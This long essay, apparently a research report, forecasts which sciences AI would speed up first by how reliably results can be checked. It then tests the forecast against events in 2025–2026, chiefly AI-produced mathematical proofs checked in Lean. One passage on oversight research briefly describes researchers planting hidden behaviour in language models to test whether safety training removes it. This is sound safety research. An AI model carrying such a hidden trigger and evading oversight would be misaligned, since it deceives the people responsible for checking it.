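The forecast covers accepted results over the two years after December 2024. Each field gets a score from 1 (poor) to 3 (good) on each of the five conditions, based on facts available by December 2024. The overall score is the harmonic mean, 5 divided by the sum of 1/score. It gives low scores more weight than an ordinary average would, because the historical cases suggest that four good conditions don't make up for a very poor one. Jones's formula uses this kind of average when θ is −1 and the resources for each task are fixed.

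| Order | Field | Reliability | Cost | Delay | Coverage | Next bottleneck | Overall | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1= | Mathematics | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.7 | Software can check a formal proof, and a proved theorem needs no experiment |
| 1= | Weather forecasting | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | Every forecast soon meets the real weather, and decades of past weather are on file |
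| 3 | Cryptanalysis (finding weaknesses in codes) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | A recovered key either works or doesn't, but many attacks are too big to run |
| 4 | Protein structure | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 | Large archive of answers, but new measurements are slow and a shape doesn't reveal what a protein does |
| 5 | Materials synthesis | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 | Making a compound is only the start of finding out whether it is useful |
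| 6 | Drug development | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.6 | Trials give good answers, slowly and at great expense |
| 7= | Psychology | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Experiments are cheap, but many results don't hold up |
| 7= | Oversight research (how people can tell what AI systems are doing and whether to trust them) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Tests run on computers, but the right answer is often unknown |

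Mathematics had a nearly perfect instrument that covered only part of the field. Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) reported in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* that Mathlib, the main library for the proof assistant Lean, contained 161,483 theorems and a large part of postgraduate mathematics. When an AI writes its proofs in Lean, each one can be checked with almost no extra effort. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used this checking to reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Ordinary written proofs are much harder to check. Even experts can struggle to verify them, and Yang and colleagues judged that AI without formal checking had mostly succeeded at problems no harder than a high-school competition. Someone who counted the labour of translating existing mathematics into Lean could reasonably score it 2 for cost, which would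 put mathematics level with cryptanalysis.

Chaos is the main limit on weather forecasting. Small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow so much that detailed forecasts are useless beyond about two weeks, and better AI can't do much about that.

Cryptanalysis loses points because its quick check works only on attacks that someone can carry out, and because a failed attack never proves that a code is safe. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate for protecting data against quantum computers, in about an hour on a single processor core, and the recovered key proved that the attack worked. But many published attacks would need more computing power than exists, so specialists have to check the reasoning. In April 2024 experts took eight days to find the mistake in a claimed quantum attack on another important family of codes.

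Materials synthesis can involve long fabrication cycles and specialised equipment, as You and colleagues point out, and the result may be doubtful even when the work is quick. In 2023 a team using a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, but other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and argued that none of them was new. A compound that forms may still be impossible to make in quantity or may fall apart after a year of use, so the next bottleneck gets a 1.

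In drug development, a large randomised trial is about the most trustworthy way to test a treatment in people. Early results suggested that finding drugs that work was still hard, even with AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 drugs AI had helped to discover succeeded in phase I trials, which mainly test safety. That was better than the industry norm. In phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs. With only ten drugs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The phase I result may also have little to do with AI, because many of the drugs acted on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

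Psychology is almost the reverse of drug development. A researcher can run an online experiment in days for a few hundred dollars, but when a large project repeated published psychology studies in 2015, only 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, according to *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026). AI can help researchers design and analyse more of these experiments, but that doesn't necessarily make any one of them more trustworthy.

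Oversight research gets the same scores for a different reason. Its experiments run on computers, but nobody can independently check whether an AI system has a hidden aim. In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere dealt with this by planting hidden behaviour in language models and testing whether safety training removed it. This is a form of calibration, and it is open to the objection Joseph Weber raised about his gravitational-wave detector, that the planted signal might not resemble the real one.

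Changing any single score by one point never moves a field between the top four and the bottom four, but the order within the bottom four is fragile. If psychology scored 2 for coverage, it would move from last to fifth. If the scores were combined with an ordinary average, drug development would overtake materials synthesis. The main forecast is therefore that the top four fields will speed up before the bottom four, and the exact ranks matter much less.

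### A forecast after the event

This order is a retrodiction, a "forecast" made after the events it covers. The facts are from 2024 or earlier, but the conditions were chosen and scored in December 2026. Anyone scoring mathematics now knows what AI did in 2025 and 2026, and could easily give coverage a 2 where a forecaster in 2024 would have given it a 1.

A real forecast from the period shows how large that bias could be. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Between them, the respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. They gave AI a 50% chance of being able to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal within 22 years, by around 2045, and of solving a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem within 27 years, by around 2050. Only six tasks had forecasts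 of more than ten years, and these two had the longest. The respondents expected AI to be able to wire a new house sooner. Asked which occupation would be among the last for AI to take over, they most often named a computing or mathematical job.

The survey asked when AI could do the whole task unaided, not when a field would speed up. Still, people who knew AI well saw the same proof assistants and ranked mathematics among the last tasks AI would be able to do. Either they gave too little weight to how easily mathematics can be checked, or its advantage is much easier to see in hindsight.

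Weather forecasting and protein structure are also poor tests. AlphaFold2 dates from 2020, and in 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat a leading conventional ten-day forecast on most measures, so anyone making this forecast at the end of 2024 would have known that AI was already speeding up both fields. That leaves six fields, with mathematics and cryptanalysis in the upper group. A random pick of two would match that pair one time in 15. Drug development couldn't show the effect within two years whatever AI did, and excluding it raises the chance to one in ten. Even a perfect match would therefore be only moderate evidence for the five conditions.

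The forecast would be wrong if materials synthesis, psychology or oversight research had gained more accepted results from AI by the end of 2026 than mathematics or cryptanalysis had. Oversight research is the most useful test of the three because a simpler rule makes the opposite prediction about it. Jones said in his talk that AI may have its biggest effects where researchers already do all their work on a computer. Most oversight research is done that way, so it should be near the top by his rule but near the bottom if reliable checking matters most. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives a stricter version of the rule, in which the decisive check must also run inside the computer. Mathematics meets that requirement, but oversight research mostly doesn't.

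The scores also assume that the instruments will not change. DeBardeleben concedes that AI should make some checking easier, because weighing evidence takes reasoning, though reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. Amodei estimated that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. He also estimated that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. If he is right, a field near the bottom of the table could gain its own equivalent of radiocarbon dating. That possibility matters less for a two-year forecast than for a twenty-year one, since radiocarbon dating took 18 years to get from invention to its first calibration curve.

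Mathematics could also lead for reasons other than proof-checking software. If AI has done just as well with ordinary written proofs that no software checked, the predicted order would be right but the explanation would be doubtful.

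## Did mathematics speed up first because proofs can be checked?

Mathematics did speed up, as forecast. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the surge from 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved the fairly well-known Erdős unit distance conjecture. Exactly six months later, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. It is less clear that proof-checking software contributed much, because mathematicians had been able to use it for about half a century and many of the AI results of 2026 came without a formal proof.

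### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant needs a statement and a proof, both written in its formal language. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) introduces Lean with a very simple theorem, 2 = 2. The user types a name, the statement and then the proof, and Lean displays whatever is still unproved. Typing "sorry" temporarily closes any gap without proving anything, so a reader of someone else's proof should check that no "sorry" remains.

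In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each inference. Suppose the library contains a proof that every multiple of 4 is even. Lean treats that theorem as a function with two inputs, a number and a proof that the number is a multiple of 4. Its output is a proof that the number is even. If an author supplies 12 and a proof that 12 is a multiple of 3, the kernel rejects the step because the second input is a proof of the wrong statement. A long proof consists of a huge number of these steps, and the kernel checks them the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and however they thought of it.

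The kernel itself can have bugs, and Lean's developers had to deal with one in the summer of 2026. People therefore recheck important proofs with independently written kernels.

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean lets a, b and c be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

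If a mistake made the formal statement false, people would soon notice, since nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. It can also be hard to find, because some statements rely on many definitions. When Buzzard wrote in November 2026, the formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem, needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's main library, Mathlib. The company Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thought the best evidence that they were right was that the proof had worked.

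### Fifty years of slow translation

In 1967, the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began designing Automath, the first proof assistant, whose language would let a computer check any proof. His student L. S. van Benthem Jutting took until 1977 to translate one short textbook about the number system into Automath.

Mathematicians later turned to proof assistants for proofs that people could hardly check by hand. Under the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, which left many of their colleagues uneasy. Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof in 2005. The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, and after about four years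 the referees would say only that they were 99% certain of it. Hales then led a project to formalise the proof, which ended in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the project took about 20 work-years and produced some 500,000 lines.

Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft in 2013, originally to prove that computer code was correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, followed in 2017. Authors can cite anything in it instead of proving it again, so each addition reduces the work needed for later proofs. In 2021, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a complicated new proof of his, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). By October 2026, Mathlib held nearly 300,000 theorems, up from about 161,000 at the end of 2024.

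The laborious part was always translating a proof that people had already written into a form a computer can check. Hales's chronology shows how quickly AI changed that. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. used AI to formalise the prime number theorem, though people had to help whenever it got stuck. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported that AI had formalised large parts of a topology textbook in two weeks, a job similar to one that took van Benthem Jutting years. In September 2026 an Anthropic model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 challenges, writing 13 million lines in 11 days. Xena's *FLT* (2026) is a rueful account by Buzzard, who had been working on the same formalisation.

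AI-written proofs are padded, so counting lines overstates the gain. But even if the Fermat proof could shrink more than 200-fold, as the Riemann proof later did, about 58,000 lines would remain. At the pace of the Kepler project, one person would need more than two years to write them.

In mathematics, then, AI made the verification instrument easy to use, which is nearly the reverse of the idea that an easy-to-use instrument makes AI good. Ordinary researchers have benefited too. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes using Lean to improve his own papers and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model.

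### Four results from the autumn of 2026

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The standard methods take about n² and n³ steps, and many results in computer science assumed that nobody could lower either exponent. On 5 October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026). For a billion numbers the first change saves less than 2% of the steps, all else equal, but any reduction in the exponent refutes the assumption. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof and that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it. Specialists who can improve a proof have usually understood it, so this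 result did not have to rely on a computer to check it.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions, each involving up to three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. OpenAI released an AI refutation with a Lean proof on 26 October. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also posted a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Lean confirmed OpenAI's result straight away, but specialists would probably have accepted it within weeks anyway, because people found simpler arguments so soon.

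The third result concerns pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. On the same day, 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). Proving this is half of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million.

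Five experts checked OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists before anyone else could see it. On 3 November they were still comparing its Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reports that two days later they hoped to release the Lean version the following week but were holding back the 1,147-page written proof. They announced the Lean release on 9 November, two weeks after OpenAI's claim, and released the rest on 25 November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, say that confirming that the formal proof was valid was the easy part. OpenAI's original formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to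 write stronger tests, which the submission passed.

The Riemann hypothesis puts the tightest possible bounds on how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Alpöge explained that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A referee reading 20 pages a day would need 34 years to finish them.

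Volunteers certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written kernels accepted the proof. For two of those kernels, there are formal proofs, assuming only set theory, that the kernel cannot accept a false proof.

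People took much longer over the Yang–Mills check than the Riemann one, although the Riemann proof is far bigger. The main reason is probably that number theorists had settled the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported that statement as part of Mathlib well before anyone had a proof.

Of the four results, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most likely case of a checker helping with discovery as well as confirmation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account, which describes the search in ordinary mathematical terms. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then made most of the progress. Alpöge says they "also formalized" the arguments,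 which suggests that the work in Lean was separate. But an early false step in a 250,000-page argument could invalidate everything after it, so Claude may well have used Lean to test pieces along the way.

### Checkers, known answers or no laboratory?

In 2024, formal checking looked like the main reason AI was improving at mathematics. AlphaProof had practised on millions of formal problems, with Lean checking its attempts, before its silver-medal result. People had to translate the olympiad questions into Lean, and one solution took three days. In July 2025, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard within the contest's time limits, writing their proofs in ordinary prose. Aristotle, Harmonic's Lean-based system, reached the same standard that summer, so both approaches work. But the prose results came before AI could formalise long proofs without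 help.

OpenAI's large release of October 2026 supports the same conclusion. It contained 722 papers, and only about 45% came with any Lean code, according to Xena. Even among the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code for about 38 doesn't state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. OpenAI's models evidently produced many research results without a complete formal proof of each. Three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This is to be expected if Lean catches mistakes, but all three would lack Lean code by chance about one time in six.

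These facts don't rule out a hidden role for formal checking. Practising in Lean could improve the proofs a model later writes in prose, but companies publish few details of how they train their strongest models, so outsiders can't measure this effect. At least one documented method reached gold-medal standard without needing Lean. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from DeepSeek, describes training one model to grade written proofs, using scores from human experts, and then using it to train another model to write them. DeepSeek had avoided AI judges when it trained DeepSeek-R1 on reasoning tasks, but here it used one and trained it not to invent errors.

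AI models can now quickly check proofs written in prose. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. These models can miss errors or report false ones, unlike a sound kernel, but they don't need the proof translated into a formal language first.

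The second explanation is that mathematics has a huge supply of problems with known answers. DeepSeek-R1 learned from these with no check on its reasoning. This explanation fits the prose results much better, but research problems have no known answers, so models have to apply what they learned on solved problems to unsolved ones. Neither verifier's law nor anything else in the argument explains why that worked as well as it did in 2026.

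The physicist Adam Frank prefers a third explanation. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026), he compares mathematics to chess because both exist entirely within formal rules, whereas the other sciences depend on experiments whose results nobody can work out in advance. He is right that working without experiments let AI progress quickly, since a model could go from idea to finished theorem without waiting for a cell culture or a clinical trial. But not all of the many subjects that need no laboratory have sped up so sharply.

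A few cases help to separate the three.

| Case | Did software check every step? | Many scored examples to learn from? | Free of experiments? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure, 2020 | No | Yes | No; experiments supplied the answers | Close to laboratory accuracy |
| Olympiad proofs in prose, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Gold-medal standard |
| Olympiad proofs in Lean, 2024 | Yes | Yes, with Lean as scorer | Yes | Silver-medal standard |
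| Philosophy, up to 2026 | No | No | Yes | No comparable surge |

The outcomes match the column for scored examples. Four cases chosen with hindsight can't prove much, and the third shows that a checker can itself supply the scores. But the cases suggest that a field can speed up without a formal checker if it has enough examples with trustworthy answers, and that not needing experiments isn't enough.

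The fifty-year wait is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that a proof assistant alone doesn't speed up a field, but for most of that time no AI could write the proofs. The absence of experiments doesn't explain the timing either, because mathematics has done without them since Euclid. The timing depended on general progress in AI, so all three explanations can only tell us why mathematics benefited so early.

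Most likely, AI got most of its mathematical skill from training on problems with known answers, and it could turn that skill into theorems within months because mathematics needs no experiments. Formal checking then determined how fast other people accepted the longest proofs. It had also begun to affect what researchers were willing to announce. According to Computational Complexity, Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Alpöge on equations for fluid flow, published three results in September 2026 but held back a fourth because its Lean verification hadn't finished. The forecast was therefore right about mathematics partly for the wrong reason. Mathematics ranked high mainly because software can check a formal proof, but a large supply of solved problems may have mattered more.

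### What a checked proof leaves open

A formal proof can be correct while the written proof beside it is wrong. Torres describes *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's September result on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow. The paper shows that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. When an AI translates a proof into Lean, it can repair a faulty step or take another route, so readers of the written version may be learning from an argument that nobody has checked.

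Assigning credit also takes work beyond checking the proof. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's Yang–Mills submission did not properly credit the earlier research its construction depends on. Checking a proof doesn't show whether the result is new, either. The timeline on Lean's website lists Erdős problem 707, which Paul Erdős had posed repeatedly since 1976, as resolved in October 2025 with an AI-written Lean proof. The mathematicians involved then discovered that Marshall Hall had published a counterexample three decades before Erdős first asked the question.

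People have barely begun to understand the Riemann proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms. It proves none of them outright and relies on the Lean code for what is missing. But progress may be quicker than the 17 million lines suggest. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted it the next day. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says that the prize rules still require broad acceptance "that flows from understanding" as well as correctness, and that the institute intends to take its time.

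The count of accepted results is therefore an incomplete measure of progress. Mathematicians now accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but most of them already believed it. They hoped a proof would give them new methods for other problems, and they can't use a method until someone has extracted it from the code. By that standard, the 3-SAT refutation, which other researchers simplified within days, has so far done more for its field.

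Lean also can't help anyone decide which theorems are worth proving. AI companies have mostly worked through questions that mathematicians had already posed, often decades ago. In an open letter that Frank quotes, leading mathematicians argue that solving problems is a means to understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics, but they similarly fear that a hasty one would do lasting damage. A clumsy definition of a basic concept can pass every check, and thousands of later proofs may depend on it.

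## Have other sciences moved in the predicted order?

Outside mathematics, the clearest gains up to December 2026 came in weather forecasting, which the forecast ranked joint first with mathematics. AI did much less for new materials, new drugs and psychology, all of which it ranked in the bottom half. Weather and drugs are poor tests of a two-year forecast, so it is more useful to look at where each field got stuck and at studies that compare many fields.

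### Weather forecasts and climate projections

Anyone can score a ten-day weather forecast once the ten days have passed. Forecasting centres have scored their own forecasts this way for decades.

GraphCast, the Google DeepMind system that beat a leading conventional forecast in 2023, learned from a reconstruction of the world's weather between 1979 and 2017. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as the current state and repeats the process, reaching ten days after 40 steps. Thirty-nine years at six-hour intervals provide about 57,000 training examples. Each contains more than 200 million numbers, so training can correct the model at every point on the globe.

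The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own AI model into regular service in February 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts this among the main signs that AI is transforming science. The centre reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on some measures, with each forecast using about a thousandth of the energy. This counts as an accepted result because specialists whose job is to judge forecasts adopted it.

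The centre still runs its physics-based model, and the AI depends on it. Each AI forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere, which the older system makes by combining a short physics-based forecast with readings from satellites, balloons and ground stations. The AI was also trained on a historical reconstruction produced by the same kind of process. AI models have trouble with weather outside the range of their training data. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the European centre's physics-based model still did better than leading AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

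Climate research shares its physics, computers and much of its data with weather forecasting, but nobody can check a projection for 2080 until then. AI can imitate existing climate models using far less computing, yet climate centres still rely on the physics-based models for their projections. That fits the idea that a long checking delay holds AI back, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the historical record contains no examples of a much warmer world for an AI to learn from.

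### Materials and the A-Lab

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that reported 41 new compounds in 2023, automated its checks as well as its experiments. The team began with 58 compounds that quantum-mechanical calculations had predicted to be stable. For each one, software trained on published recipes chose the starting powders and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and placed it in an X-ray beam.

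A machine-learning model compared the peaks in the X-ray pattern with the ones it expected, and a second program estimated how much of the product was the target compound. If the estimate was more than half, the A-Lab recorded a success. Otherwise it tried another recipe.

In 2024 Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues checked the X-ray patterns one by one. Some of the automated matches were very poor. More often, the calculations had placed each element in its own positions in the crystal. In real samples, similar elements often share positions at random, and the result is usually a known compound. The ordered and disordered versions can produce almost the same pattern, apart from a few faint peaks, so the software could report a new, ordered compound when the sample was a known, disordered one. By their count, this affected about two-thirds of the successes.

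The Berkeley team replied that a person could analyze the patterns better, but that it had aimed to show what a laboratory could do by itself. The paper's title originally ended in "novel materials", but *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* cites it with the ending "inorganic materials".

The errors came from the automated reading of the X-ray data, not from X-ray diffraction itself, since the critics found them in the same data. The forecast's middling reliability score of 2 for materials synthesis is fair when an expert reads the pattern, but an AI that runs thousands of experiments needs a check that works without an expert.

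Checking a material is also slow. As *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* explains, a proof assistant accepts a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds. The standard calculation for a material takes hours and gives only a rough guide to whether the material is stable. Making it can take months, and then someone has to interpret the result. Meanwhile, the number of candidates has grown sharply. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million predicted crystals, of which it considered about 380,000 the most stable. The following year, the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample and found little evidence of compounds that were simultaneously new, credible and useful.

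Chemists also rarely publish their failures, which leaves AI with a lopsided record to learn from. *Agentic AI Scientists* describes a 2016 experiment in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished records of failed reactions. The model then outperformed experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds. Laboratories already have notebooks full of failures, so in principle they could easily supply part of the data that materials science lacks.

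MIT has disavowed what seemed to be strong evidence that AI had sped up materials research. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which a doctoral student at MIT posted in November 2024, reported that researchers at a large company discovered 44% more materials after they got an AI tool. Economists discussed the paper widely before MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. No comparable estimate has replaced it.

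### Drugs in human trials

In September 2026, Hall wrote in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI's advances in mathematics hadn't led to anything like the same acceleration in drug discovery or experimental biology.

The first is rentosertib, for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule to block it, which took about 18 months. Phase II trial results appeared in June 2025, more than four years after the company had settled on the molecule. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. Those groups had 18 and 17 people, and their margins of error overlap. The result is encouraging, but a much larger trial has to confirm it.

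Recursion, another company that relies heavily on AI, was testing a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain. After a year of treatment, scans showed tentative signs that the drug was shrinking them. Longer follow-up didn't confirm this, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. No amount of computing would have produced the longer-term results sooner.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, has gone furthest, succeeding in two phase III trials in late 2025. Whether it counts as an AI drug is debatable, because its designers relied mostly on physics-based simulation, with some machine learning. Its target was also a safe choice. Computers found a good molecule, but earlier trials had largely established that blocking the target protein helped patients, and US regulators had approved another company's drug against it in 2022.

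This roughly matches the forecast for drug development, where checks are trustworthy but very slow. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) makes the same contrast with mathematics and adds that each biomedical test is only partly informative. Still, these three drugs entered development before 2025, so they provide almost no evidence about what the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 will do for medicine.

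### Psychology and the social sciences

Psychology has the opposite problem. Its experiments are quick, but their results often don't hold up. Some researchers are trying to replace some of these experiments with AI predictions. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues described 70 survey experiments, involving more than 100,000 people, to GPT-4 and asked it to predict how different groups of Americans would respond. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85. It was no lower for studies that hadn't been published when GPT-4 was trained, so the model can't simply have been reproducing published results.

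That is a surprisingly good result for a field near the bottom of the order. The researchers could test the model against an archive of large, well-run experiments, which most of psychology doesn't have. The archive does for survey experiments roughly what the Protein Data Bank did for protein shapes. But the model tended to overstate the size of effects, and even with a high average correlation, someone still has to run the experiment to know whether to believe a surprising prediction about a new question.

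Nobody has reported a run of accepted discoveries in psychology like the one in mathematics, but one would be hard to recognise. Mathematicians keep lists of famous open problems, so the ones AI solves are easy to count. Psychologists have nothing similar, and as Greenwald found, their disputes can go unresolved for decades. A field with good checks will therefore seem to speed up more than a field with poor ones, even if knowledge grows equally fast in both. This bias favours the forecast in every comparison, and there is no obvious way to remove it.

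### One measure across 27 disciplines

Manso, Fu and Thompson compared fields more systematically in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*. They searched for papers that tried at least two methods on the same task and reported both how well each performed and how much computing it used. They found 268, published between 2000 and early 2025, containing 2,507 comparisons between AI and an older method. "AI" here mostly means neural networks trained for one task, not chatbots or agents.

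The older methods were either traditional statistics or scientific computing, which simulates a system from its underlying equations. AI performed better than traditional statistics in about 74% of comparisons but cost roughly ten times as much on average. It performed better than scientific computing in only 48% of comparisons but was about 600 times cheaper where the papers gave figures. A field that relies on simulation will therefore see more cases where AI is both better and cheaper, regardless of the field's other characteristics. To allow for this, Manso and colleagues calculated how often AI would be both better and cheaper in each group of fields if only the mix of older methods mattered.

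| Group of fields | AI both better and cheaper | How often AI performed better, compared with what the mix of rivals predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Earth and space sciences | 38.3% | 8.4 points above |
| Environmental and agricultural sciences | 27.3% | 21.0 points above |
| Economics | 24.6% | 4.5 points above |
| Physical modelling | 21.7% | 9.3 points below |
| Engineering | 15.3% | 17.0 points below |
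| Life sciences | 8.0% | 0.5 points above |

The table leaves out a mixed group of other fields. Earth and space sciences come first, as the forecast suggests, and the life sciences come last on the first measure. But the last column shows that AI improved performance in the life sciences about as often as the mix of rivals predicts. The 8.0% figure is low mostly because AI's computing costs are higher there, which is unrelated to whether biologists can check the results.

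Economics doesn't fit the predicted order. AI did better there than in engineering, even though economists can rarely run a decisive experiment, while engineers can build something and see whether it works.

The most informative comparison is between earth and space sciences and physical modelling. In both, about 55% of the rival methods were statistical and 45% were simulations, so AI should have been better and cheaper in about 26% of cases in each. The actual figures were 38.3% for earth and space sciences and 21.7% for physical modelling. Manso and colleagues put the chance of a difference this large at about one in 100,000. That overstates the certainty if they treated the comparisons as independent, because the average paper supplied more than nine of them, but the gap is probably real. They suggest that the two groups may differ in the structure of their problems, the quality of the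 older methods, or how easily a neural network can learn from the data, but they don't mention differences in checking.

The collection of papers is a poor test of whether being able to check answers matters, because it includes only papers with a score for each method, and a score requires a known answer. It therefore leaves out questions that nobody can check, as popular AI benchmarks do. The collection can still show that fields differ for reasons other than checking.

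In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) used a language model to read the abstracts of more than 227 million works from 1960 to 2024, in 46 fields, and identify those that used AI as a research method. AI use grew exponentially after 2015 in all four broad areas of science but was concentrated in a few topics close to computer science. Papers that used AI were retracted substantially more often than other papers, except in computer science and some other physical science and engineering fields.

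The exceptions would make sense if good checks stop bad AI work before publication. Reviewers in computer science may also know more about AI, and journals can retract papers for fraud as well as error. The data end in 2024, before most of the recent growth in AI-written research.

### What scientists say, and what they use AI for

Three AI companies published studies of working scientists in autumn 2026. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, combined a survey with about 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models. Most of the team worked at Google or Google DeepMind. The scientists they surveyed said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research.

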